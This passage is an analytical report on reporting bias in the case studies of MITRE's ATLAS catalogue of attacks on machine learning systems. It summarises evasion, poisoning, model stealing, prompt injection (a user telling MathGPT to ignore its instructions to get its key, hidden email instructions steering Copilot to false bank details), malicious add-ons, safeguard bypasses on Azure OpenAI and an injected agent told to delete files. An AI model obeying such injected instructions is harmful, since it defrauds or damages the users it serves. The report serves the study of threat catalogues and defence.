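# Reporting bias in the case studies behind adversarial machine learning threat catalogues

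## What is an adversarial machine learning threat catalogue, and what is it used for?

An adversarial machine learning threat catalogue is a public, structured list of ways to attack systems built on machine learning, usually with examples. Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from training data instead of following hand-written rules. This exposes them to attacks that ordinary software does not face, such as corrupting the training data or searching for inputs that the trained model handles wrongly. The best-known catalogue is ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems). MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains it and modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of conventional cyberattacks.

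Security teams use ATLAS to decide what to monitor and to plan red-team exercises, in which a friendly team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. Before a system enters service, safety analysts also use ATLAS to list what could go wrong with it. How far they can trust that list depends on where the catalogue's entries come from. An attack reaches a catalogue only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an attack, writes it down and makes it public.

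### The main families of attack

In a September 2020 draft of ATLAS's predecessor, MITRE (2020) defined most of the attack families that specialists still use. Prompt injection was added later, as large language models spread. The catalogue's data file, MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), contains examples of most of these families.

- In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input so that a trained model gives the answer the attacker wants. Researchers at Skylight Cyber found a string that, when they appended it to a malicious file, got the file past Cylance's AI malware detector.
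- In a poisoning attack, the attacker contaminates the data from which a model learns. Somebody flooded VirusTotal, a service for sharing malware samples, with mutated copies of one ransomware family. Several security vendors then began to classify the copies as ransomware, although many of them would not run.
- In model extraction, or model stealing, the attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a working copy. A group at Berkeley copied commercial translation services this way, then used the copy to find inputs that made Google Translate drop sentences or produce vulgar output.
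- In model inversion, the attacker uses careful queries to recover secret information that the model holds, such as features of its training data.
- In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that a language model treats as an instruction, against the developer's intention. MathGPT was a web application in which GPT-3 turned maths questions into code that the application then ran. In January 2023 one user told it to ignore its instructions and obtained the application's secret access key.
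- In a supply-chain compromise, the attacker tampers with a component before the victim installs it. In December 2022 an unknown attacker uploaded a malicious package under the name of a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, and the installer fetched the malicious version.

Real attacks often combine several techniques. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported that attackers steal a model mainly to help them evade it, and that they mix these methods with traditional ones such as phishing.

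### How ATLAS arose

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue grew out of a 2013 exercise at Fort Meade, where observers noticed that the red team was not behaving like real intruders. They rebuilt the exercise around attack data from honeypots, which are decoy systems that attract intruders, as the project's leader recounted in Help Net Security's *MITRE ATT&CK project leader on why the framework remains vital* (2023). The work produced a spreadsheet of intrusion techniques, which MITRE later published as ATT&CK. According to MITRE's design paper for the catalogue (2020), the contents come largely from publicly reported incidents involving suspected "advanced persistent threat" groups, meaning skilled and well-resourced attackers who stay in a network for a long time, with offensive research as an additional source. The April 2026 edition lists 178 attacker groups and 59 campaigns (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

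ATLAS had a different starting point. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, interviewed machine learning developers and security staff at 28 organisations. Only 5 reported working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer about their defences, 22 said they lacked the right tools. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, apparently because it includes three government bodies that gave no satisfactory answer.) One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" compared with phishing and malware.

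The sample of 28 organisations was small, left out start-ups and came mostly from the United States or Europe. But 22 of them worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, healthcare and cybersecurity, and all had fairly mature machine learning projects, so awareness elsewhere was probably no higher.

The interviewers, all at Microsoft, proposed a curated repository of attacks, preferably as an extension of MITRE's framework. They asked researchers who publish a new type of attack to register it there. So published research was an intended source of entries before the catalogue existed. This made sense at the time because organisations that cannot recognise attacks on their models are unlikely to report many.

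Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix in October 2020. Microsoft described its contents as attacks that it and MITRE had "vetted to be effective against production ML systems". An attack can meet that standard even if no criminal has ever tried it. Mikel Rodriguez, then a research director at MITRE, instead emphasised real-world incidents in an interview published by MITRE. He said analysts would get threat models grounded in such incidents, because trying to imagine every possible vulnerability is unproductive. The first case studies served both aims, since they included frauds and acts of sabotage as well as exercises that Microsoft and MITRE had run themselves.

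According to MITRE's *Case Studies Page*, the founders chose these cases to cover a range of attacks, attackers (from average users to fully equipped red teams), ways to host a model and uses. Variety is a sensible aim for teaching material, but cases chosen for variety cannot show how common each kind is. MITRE also asks contributors to submit only attacks on production or commercial systems, and only if they have permission to share the information. MITRE's *March 2022* (2022) repeats both conditions.

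MITRE relaunched the matrix as ATLAS in 2021. By October of that year, MITRE had imported 14 of the matrix's 16 tactics from ATT&CK, according to its *October 2021* (2021). The structure therefore came from a catalogue of observed intrusions, while much of the content came from elsewhere. In *ATLAS*, MITRE describes the evidence as real-world observations, demonstrations by red teams and security groups, and "the state of the possible from academic research".

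The catalogue has since grown quickly. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that one project with industry added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. They also report a move to monthly releases. The 16 companies they thank include Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorganChase and Siemens.

### Tactics, techniques and case studies

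A tactic in ATLAS is an attacker's aim at one stage of an attack, such as gaining access or causing damage. A technique is a method for reaching that aim. A case study records one attack as a sequence of techniques.

The record for Tay is a short example. Microsoft launched this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within 24 hours, after users had taught it to post abuse. MITRE breaks the attack into four steps:

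| Step | Tactic | Technique | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI Model Access | AI-Enabled Product or Service | The attackers sent Tay messages on Twitter. |
| 2 | Initial Access | AI Supply Chain Compromise: Data | Tay learned from its conversations, so the messages became training data. |
| 3 | Persistence | Poison Training Data | The attackers kept feeding Tay racist and offensive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function. |
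| 4 | Impact | Erode AI Model Integrity | Tay began to produce such language unprompted, towards users who had no part in the attack. |

Each case study also carries a type. An incident is a case that MITRE records as a real-world event, and Tay is one. An exercise is an attack that researchers or a red team carried out as a test or demonstration. CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) draws the same line, between real-world attacks and realistic red-teaming. (CTID is MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which runs the project with industry.)

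The line between incidents and exercises is not always clear. MITRE classifies the exposure of source code at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, as an incident, although the people who gained access were security researchers. It classifies the MathGPT attack as an exercise, but that attack made a live public service hang.

Techniques carry a separate grade, the maturity label, which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) introduced in September 2025. There are three:

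- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: a red-team exercise, or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system, has shown the technique to be effective.
- Realized: a threat actor has used the technique in a real-world incident.

These labels grade the kind of evidence that exists for a technique. Analysts cannot infer from them how often a technique is used, because MITRE's wording requires only one incident for the Realized label.

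### What other catalogues rest on

Other lists that an analyst might check ATLAS against draw partly on the same material. Contributors submit the entries in the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports on AVID's public site; one of the reports traces back to a tweet about biased output from a language model. The same review describes the AI Security and Privacy Guide from OWASP, a non-profit software security community, as a structured overview of attack types and recommended controls, not a database of cases. AI 100-2, a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is a taxonomy of attacks and defences based on a survey of the research literature.

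Tay is an example of this overlap. MITRE's record of it cites entries in AVID and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI. All three entries describe the same event, so they are evidence of only one incident. Similarly, if ATLAS and NIST both list an attack because they relied on the same academic paper, the second listing adds no evidence that anyone uses the attack.

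### From a catalogue entry to a hazard

In safety analysis, a hazard is a system state or condition that can lead to harm. A technique is something an attacker does, so an analyst has to translate it into such a state or condition before adding it to a hazard list.

For example, an analyst might consider whether the technique Poison Training Data threatens a model that a hospital uses to rank incoming patients by urgency. The analyst first checks whether the technique could apply, which depends on whether the model learns from data that an outsider, or a careless or hostile insider, can influence. It does if it retrains every month on corrections that staff enter. Next, the analyst works out what state a successful attack would leave the system in. Here, the model would rank some urgent patients as non-urgent without anyone noticing. The analyst then traces the harm, which is late treatment,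 and lists the undetected misranking as a candidate hazard. It remains a candidate until the analyst has checked whether existing safeguards prevent it, and how severe and likely it is.

Techniques rarely map one to one onto hazards. Honest mistakes in the staff's corrections or a tampered component could produce the same misranking. One technique can also lead to several hazards in the same system.

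Likelihood is difficult to assess. Siva Kumar and colleagues suggest red teaming, but many analysts have no red team and may be tempted to rely on a catalogue's dozens of examples instead. The September 2020 draft from MITRE warned against this use because the matrix only collected known techniques and offered no means of ranking risks. Six years later, the advice is less strict, and Cunningham and Dotter present filtering by maturity label as a way for users to "better prioritize emerging versus mature threats".

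Hazard completeness is the share of the hazards relevant to the system under analysis that appear on the hazard list. The analyst can count the hazards on the list but has no direct way to count all the relevant ones, so any claim of completeness needs an argument. Omissions matter because a hazard missing from the list gets no likelihood estimate and no safeguard designed for it, whereas engineers can correct a poor estimate as evidence comes in. The same draft acknowledged that it listed only "known bad", in a field where researchers kept discovering new classes of attack.

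### Reporting bias

Reporting bias is a systematic difference between the attacks that occur and those that people record, caused by the way reports arise. It can be described precisely using the recording probability, which is the chance that an attack of a given kind ends up in the catalogue. If N attacks of one kind occur and each has recording probability p, the catalogue will hold about N × p of them.

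As a hypothetical example, suppose fraudsters attack face-recognition checks 1,000 times, and 1 attack in 500 reaches the catalogue. Pranksters deface public chatbots 20 times, and half of these cases reach it. The catalogue then holds 2 frauds and 10 defacements, which makes defacement look five times as common as fraud when fraud was actually 50 times as common.

MITRE states in its ATT&CK design paper that organisations do not publicly report the vast majority of the incidents they discover, and Krawczyk and colleagues write that many attacks on AI systems go unreported. If every kind of attack had the same low probability of being recorded, the catalogue would be small, but its proportions would be roughly right, apart from chance. The bias arises because this probability differs between kinds of attack. Exercises complicate this further because the number of each kind depends on what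 researchers choose to test.

Famous cases can also shape what people worry about. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would hurt them most, poisoning was the most common answer. It was chosen 10 times, while adversarial examples (the inputs used in evasion) were chosen twice. The interviewers suspected that Tay's fame was one reason.

Reporting bias affects which attacks get reported, which is a separate problem from errors in a single report. The early case study of Tay on MITRE's page blamed "average users of Twitter", while the current record names users of the message board 4chan. Whichever account is closer to the truth, correcting it improves one record but doesn't change which attacks are in the catalogue. The catalogue could still give a badly wrong picture of which attacks are common even if every case study in it were accurate.

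## What do the case studies in MITRE ATLAS consist of?

In July 2026 MITRE (2026) released a version of the ATLAS data file with 68 case studies, of which 18 are incidents and 50 are exercises. The exercises, nearly three in four of the records, describe attacks by researchers or red teams, who publish their results, whereas criminals have good reason not to. Reading all 68 records shows that the distinction between the two labels is less clear than it appears, and that a single record can cover anything from one demonstration to more than a year of fraud.

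### What a record contains

Each record has a name, a prose description, a list of references, a type (incident or exercise), an actor, a target and a date, which MITRE gives to the nearest day, month or year. It also has an identifier and the dates MITRE created and last changed it. Incidents can also have a reporter field. A separate part of the file holds the steps of each attack. For every step, MITRE gives the technique, the tactic, a short account of what happened and the next step.

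The case studies have no fields for severity, the victim's sector, the people harmed or whether the attack succeeded. An analyst working on the hospital model described earlier therefore cannot filter the records for healthcare and has to read the descriptions.

The descriptions only occasionally fill these gaps. Four of the 18 incidents include a sum of money, and two of those sums are estimates of exposure, not measured losses. In ShadowRay, attackers exploited computing clusters that ran Ray, a widely used framework for AI workloads. The security company Oligo valued the compromised machines at nearly $1 billion. In LLM Jacking, criminals used stolen credentials to run language models at other people's expense. The security company Sysdig estimated a worst-case cost of $46,000 a day for a single model.

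Five records cite no references, so readers have no published account to check them against. The five describe the VirusTotal poisoning, two exercises by Microsoft, one by MITRE's own red team, and one by iProov, which sells face verification.

Some of the dates are also inconsistent. According to MITRE, attackers compromised PyTorch between 25 and 30 December 2022, but the record's creation date is 3 February 2022, ten months before the attack. MITRE dates the bypass of Cylance's malware detector to 7 September 2019 but cites a blog post about it from 18 July. The ShadowRay record has a creation date in March 2025, although CTID had announced the case study in September 2024. These inconsistencies don't change which attacks are in the file, but they make it a poor source for exact timing.

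### Years

With that caution, the date field gives this distribution:

| Year | Incidents | Exercises | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2019 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2020 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 2021 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2023 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 2024 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 2025 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| 2026 (to July) | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| All | 18 | 50 | 68 |

MITRE filled the first version of the catalogue in late 2020, largely with recent cases, and then added only three records before March 2023, so the dip in 2021 and 2022 is not evidence of a lull in attacks. The peak in 2025 likewise coincides with the period when MITRE and its industry partners were adding records fastest.

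### Targets

MITRE names each target but does not sort targets by type, so any grouping involves some judgement. For instance, a tampered add-on for an AI assistant could count as an attack on the assistant or on the software supply chain. The table below counts such cases as attacks on the assistant.

| Kind of target | Incidents | Exercises | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, chatbots, AI agents and their add-ons | 7 | 31 | Tay, ChatGPT, Microsoft 365 Copilot |
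| Shared parts and infrastructure for building AI | 3 | 7 | PyTorch, Ray clusters, models on Hugging Face |
| Detectors of malware, phishing and spam, and their data | 3 | 5 | Cylance, VirusTotal |
| Face recognition and identity checks | 4 | 2 | Clearview AI, ID.me |
| Other | 1 | 5 | Google Translate, Google Photos |

More than half of the records concern language models. Most of the exercises in this group use prompt injection, often with instructions hidden in something the model reads on a user's behalf. In a red-team exercise in August 2024, the security company Zenity sent an email containing false bank details to an organisation that used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a user's mail and files. Hidden instructions in the same email made Copilot ignore its other sources. An employee who asked Copilot for a supplier's bank details before a transfer would have received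 the attacker's account number, with a reference that appeared trustworthy.

Identity checks are the only group in which incidents outnumber exercises. The group has just six records, so this could be chance, but the proportion of exercises in the whole file does not hold for every kind of system.

### Actors and reporters

The actors in the two types of record hardly overlap:

| Actor | Incidents | Exercises |
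|---|---|---|
| Security companies | 1 | 27 |
| Individual researchers and their blogs | 0 | 10 |
| Universities, once together with companies | 0 | 6 |
| Microsoft teams | 0 | 5 |
| MITRE, and the research team of a news site | 0 | 2 |
| Unknown | 9 | 0 |
| Individual offenders and online crowds | 4 | 0 |
| Named criminal or state-backed groups | 3 | 0 |
| AI companies | 1 | 0 |

Three contributors account for 13 of the 50 exercises. The security blog Embrace the Red is the actor in five, Microsoft's teams in another five, and the security company Palo Alto Networks in three. Their choices of what to test therefore have a visible effect on the catalogue.

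In six exercises, the target was the actor's own product. Microsoft ran three of these, Palo Alto Networks two and Kaspersky one. In one of the Palo Alto cases, MITRE names the company's detector of suspicious domain names as the target, but the steps describe tests on a publicly available model of the same general kind. A successful attack on a stand-in is weaker evidence than one on the product that customers use.

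Security companies sometimes supply the records. Trend Micro says it submitted one exercise, which it describes as the first ATLAS study of an attack path through cloud and container systems. Its researchers found more than 8,000 misconfigured container registries, which are stores of packaged software, open to the internet. About 70% allowed outsiders to alter their contents, and the registries held over 1,000 different AI models. Defenders can use the finding because it identifies a weakness that attackers could exploit, but the description includes no attack on a particular victim.

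For half of the incidents, nobody has publicly identified the attacker. Reporters are better documented, and MITRE gives one for every incident except Clearview AI:

- Security companies reported eight, usually after finding the attack in the course of their own research.
- The developer or supplier of the attacked system reported six: Microsoft (twice), PyTorch, ID.me, Amazon and Anthropic.
- Other companies reported two. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, reported the Shanghai fraud, and a Microsoft response team reported malware that it found while investigating a compromised system.
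- Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported one.

None of the reporters is an organisation that had only bought and used an AI system. The California benefits office and the Shanghai tax office were both victims of fraud, but ATLAS credits the first report to a supplier and the second to an outside company.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI makes a tool that searches publicly available photographs for a matching face, and police forces use it. The company protected its source code with a password, but an incorrect setting let anyone register an account. In 2020 a researcher from the security company spiderSilk registered one. The code contained working credentials that exposed the company's cloud storage, about 70,000 video samples, copies of its applications and access tokens for its internal messaging.

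These events make up the first two of the four steps in MITRE's record. The other two describe what an adversary "could have" done next: download training data and study the company's models, then tamper with future releases so that the face recognition failed or misidentified people. The record contains no report of anyone doing either, but MITRE presents both steps in the same format as the ones that took place and lists their techniques among those the case "employs".

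The two machine learning steps are hypothetical, and the actual incident was a conventional security failure. An automated count of techniques across all incidents would include both steps. A single incident is enough for a technique to be labelled Realized, so it matters whether the technique was actually used.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

In Shanghai, two people defeated the face recognition service that guarded the local government's tax system. MITRE describes the attack in eight steps. The attackers bought personal details and high-definition face photographs on an online black market and used them to register accounts. They then bought cheap customised phones and installed altered system software and an application that substitutes a prepared video for the camera's output. Another program turned the photographs into videos with realistic effects such as blinking. The recognition service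 accepted the videos, which gave the pair access to the tax system. They used it to send invoices to supposed clients of a shell company and collected $77 million.

This record fits the incident label well because the attackers were criminals, the system was in use, and the attack depended on deceiving the model. MITRE (2023) used it as the example in an ATLAS fact sheet to support the statement that real-world attacks on AI-enabled systems are happening. The fact sheet calls it an "adversarial attack", a phrase that specialists often associate with mathematically optimised inputs. These attackers used black-market data, modified phones and off-the-shelf software, without any such optimisation.

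The date in the record is 2020, but the scheme began in 2018 according to the description, so an analyst cannot tell from the fields how long the fraud ran before anyone stopped it.

### ID.me

ID.me verifies identities for US public bodies, partly by comparing the photograph on an identity document with a selfie. Between October 2020 and December 2021, one man used it to file at least 180 false unemployment claims in California. According to MITRE, he collected stolen identities and obtained fake driving licences that combined the victims' details with photographs of himself in various wigs. He wore the same wig for the matching selfie. The authorities approved dozens of the claims and paid at least $3.4 million. In May 2023 a court sentenced him to six years and nine months in prison for this and another fraud.

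In this case the face comparison arguably worked as intended, since the licence and the selfie showed the same man. The weakness lay in accepting a forged licence. A more accurate face-matching model would not have stopped him, so an analyst who files this case under "evasion" and tries to fix the model will probably choose the wrong safeguard.

MITRE tends to give a long-running criminal campaign one record and each separately published demonstration its own. The ID.me case study covers at least 180 fraudulent claims over 15 months. Four demonstrations against OpenClaw, a personal AI assistant that people run on their own devices, each have a case study, although researchers published them within ten days of each other in January and February 2026. The 18 incidents therefore represent far more than 18 attacks. The LLM Jacking record includes a note that the attack was still continuing in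 April 2025 and that the case study covers only the first report.

### MathGPT

The MathGPT attack had the kind of effects expected of an incident. A user obtained the application's secret key and made the service hang. The key gave access to GPT-3 at the application's expense, so the user could have used up its budget. The operators had to filter certain prompts and replace the key.

MITRE nevertheless classifies the case as an exercise, probably because the user, Ludwig-Ferdinand Stumpp, told the operators what he had found and how. The description still contains the words "in this incident".

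That explanation fits nearly every case study in the file. Researchers, red teams or people acting like them carried out all 50 exercises. Clearview AI is the only incident whose actor is known to have been doing research. The type therefore depends on who attacked and why, and has little to do with what happened to the system or its users. This rule rests partly on assumption, because the attacker is unknown in half of the incidents.

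Clearview AI is the clear exception, and a later record makes it look like an inconsistency. In January 2026 the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of control interfaces for ClawdBot, as OpenClaw was then called, exposed on the internet. He could reach credentials for the owners' other services and, in at least one case, gained full control of the environment the assistant ran in. This closely resembles what spiderSilk's researcher did at Clearview AI, but MITRE labels the ClawdBot case an exercise and the Clearview AI case an incident. If MITRE applied the same rule to both, there would be 17 incidents and 51 exercises.

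Some exercises also reached people who had not agreed to take part. O'Reilly published an add-on for the same assistant containing a hidden instruction, and 16 users downloaded and ran it in the first eight hours. He used the access only to warn them. In 2023 another researcher created accounts on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models, in the names of real organisations. Employees of those organisations asked to join the accounts, which gave him control over any models they uploaded. A safety analyst who excludes the exercises as laboratory work would miss this evidence that ordinary users fall for such attacks.

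### What the incidents amount to

The incident label does not guarantee a harmful attack. Besides Clearview AI, four of the 18 incidents describe attempts that failed or tools whose effect on actual victims is unclear:

- In December 2022 a commercial phishing detector's logs showed fake web pages with altered brand logos. The alterations fooled the model that compares a page's appearance with that of known brands, but other parts of the detector flagged the pages.
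- In June 2025 Check Point, a security company, analysed a piece of malware containing text meant to persuade an AI malware detector that the file was harmless. The text did not work on the models that Check Point tested, and the malware itself looked unfinished.
- In July 2025 somebody inserted code into an extension for Amazon Q, Amazon's AI assistant. The code was supposed to start an AI agent with orders to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the tampered version, but a syntax error stopped the code from running.
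- ProKYC is a tool for creating fake identity documents and selfie videos, which its makers sell to criminals. MITRE's steps set out how a buyer could use it, without following a particular fraud.

Failed attempts belong in the catalogue because they show what attackers are trying. The phishing case is especially useful for judging safeguards, because one layer of the defence failed while the others held. But the file has no field for success, so a simple count of cases gives the failed attack on Amazon Q the same weight as the Shanghai fraud.

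In seven of the other 13 incidents, attackers used or abused AI systems without deceiving, corrupting or copying a model:

- The malicious PyTorch package exposed sensitive information from the machines on which it was installed.
- The ShadowRay attackers took over clusters that accepted outside commands without authentication. They had been doing so for at least seven months when Oligo discovered it.
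- The LLM Jacking group stole cloud credentials and resold access to the models.
- Unknown attackers hid malware in model files on Hugging Face. They had deliberately damaged the files, so that the malware ran before loading failed and the site's scanner did not flag it.
- An attacker copied an email add-on for AI agents and published harmless versions until it passed 1,000 downloads a week. The next version secretly sent the attacker a copy of every email.
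- Spies used an OpenAI programming interface as a hidden channel for sending commands to malware in a compromised system.
- Malware that Ukrainian authorities attributed to APT28, a Russian state-backed group, asked a language model to write its commands on the infected computer.

In the last two cases, the attackers used the AI service to attack something else. MITRE lists OpenAI's interface as the target in the first of these, but the organisation under attack was the one that owned the compromised system. An analyst who relied on the target field would misidentify who was harmed.

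That leaves six incidents in which somebody deceived a model, corrupted its data, extracted its abilities or bypassed its safeguards: Tay, VirusTotal, the Shanghai fraud, ID.me and two recent cases. In one, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries to train their own models on answers from its model Claude. In the other, a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used Microsoft customers' exposed credentials and custom software to bypass the safeguards on the Azure OpenAI service. The group's own customers then generated illicit material, including non-consensual intimate images of celebrities.

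Six is a small number, and other readers might classify some cases differently. ID.me is doubtful for the reason given above, and the evidence that Claude was copied comes from the company making the complaint. Still, the headline figure of 18 combines quite different events, and only some are relevant to how a model behaves under attack.

### How the newer records change the picture

The catalogue held 13 case studies until October 2021, when MITRE added two. It reached 33 at the end of September 2025. MITRE added 35 more over the next ten months, more than in the previous five years. Some of this growth came from the project that Cunningham and Dotter describe, which also introduced new submission forms and a faster process for analysing major AI security events.

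| Records added | Total | Incidents | Language-model targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to December 2020 | 13 | 4 | 2 |
| 2021 to September 2025 | 20 | 6 | 8 |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 35 | 8 | 28 |

The targets have changed the most. The first 13 records dealt mostly with malware and spam detectors, face recognition, and image or translation services. Only Tay and a replication of OpenAI's GPT-2 involved language models that generate text. In the latest batch, four in five records concern language models or agents. A hazard list drawn from the newest entries would therefore cover office assistants in detail but include very little about models that classify images or rank patients.

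The proportion of incidents has not risen. It was 31% in the first batch, 30% in the second and 23% in the latest, a difference that could easily be chance with numbers this small. The attackers have become more varied. APT28 is the first attacker in the file that MITRE describes as state-backed, and the three companies accused by Anthropic are the first commercial ones. Only two of the eight newest incidents, the Anthropic and Storm-2139 cases, are among the six in which someone defeated a model or its safeguards.

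MITRE also adds some records long after the event. It added the four OpenClaw demonstrations within two weeks of the earliest, but didn't add the phishing case from December 2022 until September 2025. Of the 12 records dated 2024, it added seven in November 2025 or later, and it added the Storm-2139 case only in June 2026. The totals for 2025 and 2026 are therefore likely to grow, and differences between recent years will partly reflect how much of its backlog MITRE has processed.

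## Why do some attacks become case studies and others not?

Attacks drop out of the record in stages. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe the route into a database as a funnel with six filters. They wrote about databases based on news reports, such as the AI Incident Database, but the filters also fit ATLAS:

- Detection: harm occurs, and somebody is in a position to notice it.
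- Attribution: somebody recognises that an AI system failed.
- Recording: somebody makes a record, and the record survives.
- Disclosure and reporting: the record reaches a person who reports it.
- Capture: the people who run the database pick up the report.
- Scope: the report fits the database's definition of what belongs in it.

An attack that fails at any one of these stays out of the catalogue. ATLAS also requires evidence that somebody attacked the system, so attribution there includes ruling out an accident.

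### Detection

Attacks with public effects are the easiest to detect. Anybody could read Tay's abusive messages on Twitter. Attacks are much harder to notice when the system still seems to work. If somebody poisons a bank's fraud model so that it approves one pattern of payments, the model still catches most fraud, and the payments it misses look like ordinary errors. Model extraction is hard to detect because an attacker's queries can look just like a paying customer's. The campaign Anthropic reported involved about 16 million queries, and a much smaller one might have gone unnoticed.

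Detection also depends on what the operator monitors. On its early page of case studies, MITRE wrote that machine learning systems in production have "little to no logging and alerting" for their use. Monitoring may have improved since, but an operator without logs will usually learn of an attack only from its consequences.

Failed attacks often have no consequences, and they go unreported, as Mengesha and colleagues point out. The December 2022 attack using phishing pages is one of the few exceptions in ATLAS, because the detector's logs preserved a record of the attempt.

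### Attribution

Prompt injection is fairly easy to attribute when the attacker types into a chatbot, because the hostile instruction is visible in the conversation. Instructions hidden in an email or a web page are harder to find.

A bank whose fraud model has been poisoned first sees higher losses. Its investigators will probably look for stolen cards, a dishonest employee or a new kind of scam before they suspect the training data. Many will never suspect the data, given that few of the organisations Siva Kumar and colleagues interviewed knew about attacks on machine learning.

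Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes, a case among the least likely to enter a database. Nobody affected can afford to pursue it, no journalist reports it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anybody having named the pattern. The example involves no attacker, but a deliberately poisoned scoring model could go unrecorded in the same way.

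Errors at this stage can also add cases. An intrusion that would attract little attention elsewhere may enter an AI catalogue because the compromised machines were running AI software. ShadowRay is in ATLAS although the attackers did not deceive or corrupt any model.

### Recording

An ATLAS case study needs a sequence of steps, so a note that "losses rose in March" is not enough. The useful evidence of an attack on a chatbot is easy to keep, because a single screenshot may hold the prompt, the answer and the date.

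Evidence of poisoning is bulkier and easier to lose. Investigators need the contaminated training data, the version of the model trained on it, and a way to tell the attacker's examples from the rest. A firm that retrains its model every month and overwrites the old version may destroy this evidence without knowing that it mattered. If the retraining also happens to repair the model, nobody has much reason to investigate.

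### Disclosure and the incentives of each source

Once somebody has a usable record, disclosure depends largely on what that person or organisation gains from it.

Academics need publications, and a successful attack on a well-known product makes a good paper. A failed attack is harder to publish, so the literature leans towards methods that work. Even so, universities account for only six of the 50 exercises in ATLAS, probably because much academic work uses laboratory models, which the ATLAS rules for case studies exclude.

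Security vendors publish for commercial reasons. A well-documented attack persuades customers that the threat is real and that the vendor understands it. A place in the catalogue also has marketing value. PromptArmor, an AI security vendor, lists among its case studies a page titled *MITRE Atlas*, with the line "See how MITRE Atlas leverages PromptArmor insights". This incentive does not make vendors' findings false, and Trend Micro's discovery of thousands of exposed container registries was useful. But vendors have more reason to publicise attacks their products address than attacks they cannot stop.

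Researchers can also withhold findings for commercial reasons. *Buying Into the Bias* (Christey and Martin, 2013) mentions a prominent researcher who had published many flaws in industrial control software, then started a business and kept the details of new flaws private as a competitive advantage. Christey and Martin, who both maintained large databases of software vulnerabilities, expected journalists to interpret the resulting counts without knowing about this change.

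A red team that tests its own employer needs the employer's permission to publish. Firms are more likely to give it if they have fixed the problem and the story makes them look good. Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and Kaspersky, the three companies in ATLAS that attacked their own products, all sell security products, so the exercises also demonstrated their expertise. A bank gains much less from announcing that its staff fooled its fraud model, and the announcement might help criminals do the same.

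Organisations that suffer an attack have the most to lose from publicity, which may bring lawsuits, questions from regulators and further attacks. Even when an incident is already public, the firms involved seldom add to the account. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) reports that only 5.8% of entries added to the AI Incident Database since its editors began collecting responses have had a formal response from a developer or deployer. Firms are presumably even less willing to be the first to disclose an incident. Some laws require them to report certain incidents to authorities, but those reports need not become public.

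Individual victims have less reason to stay silent, and many can post about what happened to them, but they usually see only the result. If someone uses a fake selfie video to empty a person's bank account, the victim may not know that a face recognition model accepted the video.

Prosecutors publish charges and argue cases in open court, and can compel evidence that a victim would prefer to keep private. But they need a suspect, and nobody has publicly identified the attacker in half of the incidents in ATLAS. They also have to prove a crime, which may not require explaining how a model failed. In the ID.me case, a court could convict the man of fraud without deciding whether the face comparison had worked as designed.

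Journalists look for events that readers will understand and care about. According to Mengesha and colleagues, news-based databases over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow and diffuse ones. Richards and colleagues found that coverage also varies widely, from 1 to 58 reports per incident across 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. They cite several critics who say that media reports generally lack the technical detail developers need to avoid repeating a failure. This lack of detail also makes news coverage a weak basis for an ATLAS record, in which MITRE has to name the technique used at each step.

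### Capture: how ATLAS finds its cases

A public account of an attack enters ATLAS only if somebody sends it to MITRE or if MITRE and its partners find it.

In March 2022 MITRE introduced a form called the Case Study Builder. A contributor describes the attack, matches each step to a technique, downloads the resulting file and emails it to the ATLAS team. Secure AI, a recent project with industry, has since added new ways to propose case studies, techniques and safeguards. Anyone can contribute, but in practice the process favours people who already know the catalogue and can describe an attack in its terms, so a researcher at a security vendor can contribute much more easily than a clerk in a benefits office.

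The only case study that MITRE added in September 2025, apparently the phishing case from December 2022, came from a user submission. The same update added 15 techniques and sub-techniques, most of them about AI agents, and MITRE developed the agent techniques with the security company Zenity. A firm that specialises in one kind of system can therefore influence which techniques the catalogue lists, as well as its examples.

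MITRE's partners also look for cases themselves. In 2024 CTID, which runs Secure AI, described how it had identified a batch of new case studies. MITRE (2024) listed 16 collaborators on the project, and Cunningham and Dotter thanked 16 in May 2026. Ten organisations appear in both lists, which makes 22 in all:

| Kind of organisation | Both lists | 2024 only | 2026 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Citigroup, JPMorganChase, Standard Chartered | None | Lloyds Banking Group, National Australia Bank |
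| Security companies | AttackIQ, CrowdStrike | BlueRock, Cato Networks, HiddenLayer | Ensign InfoSecurity, Fortinet |
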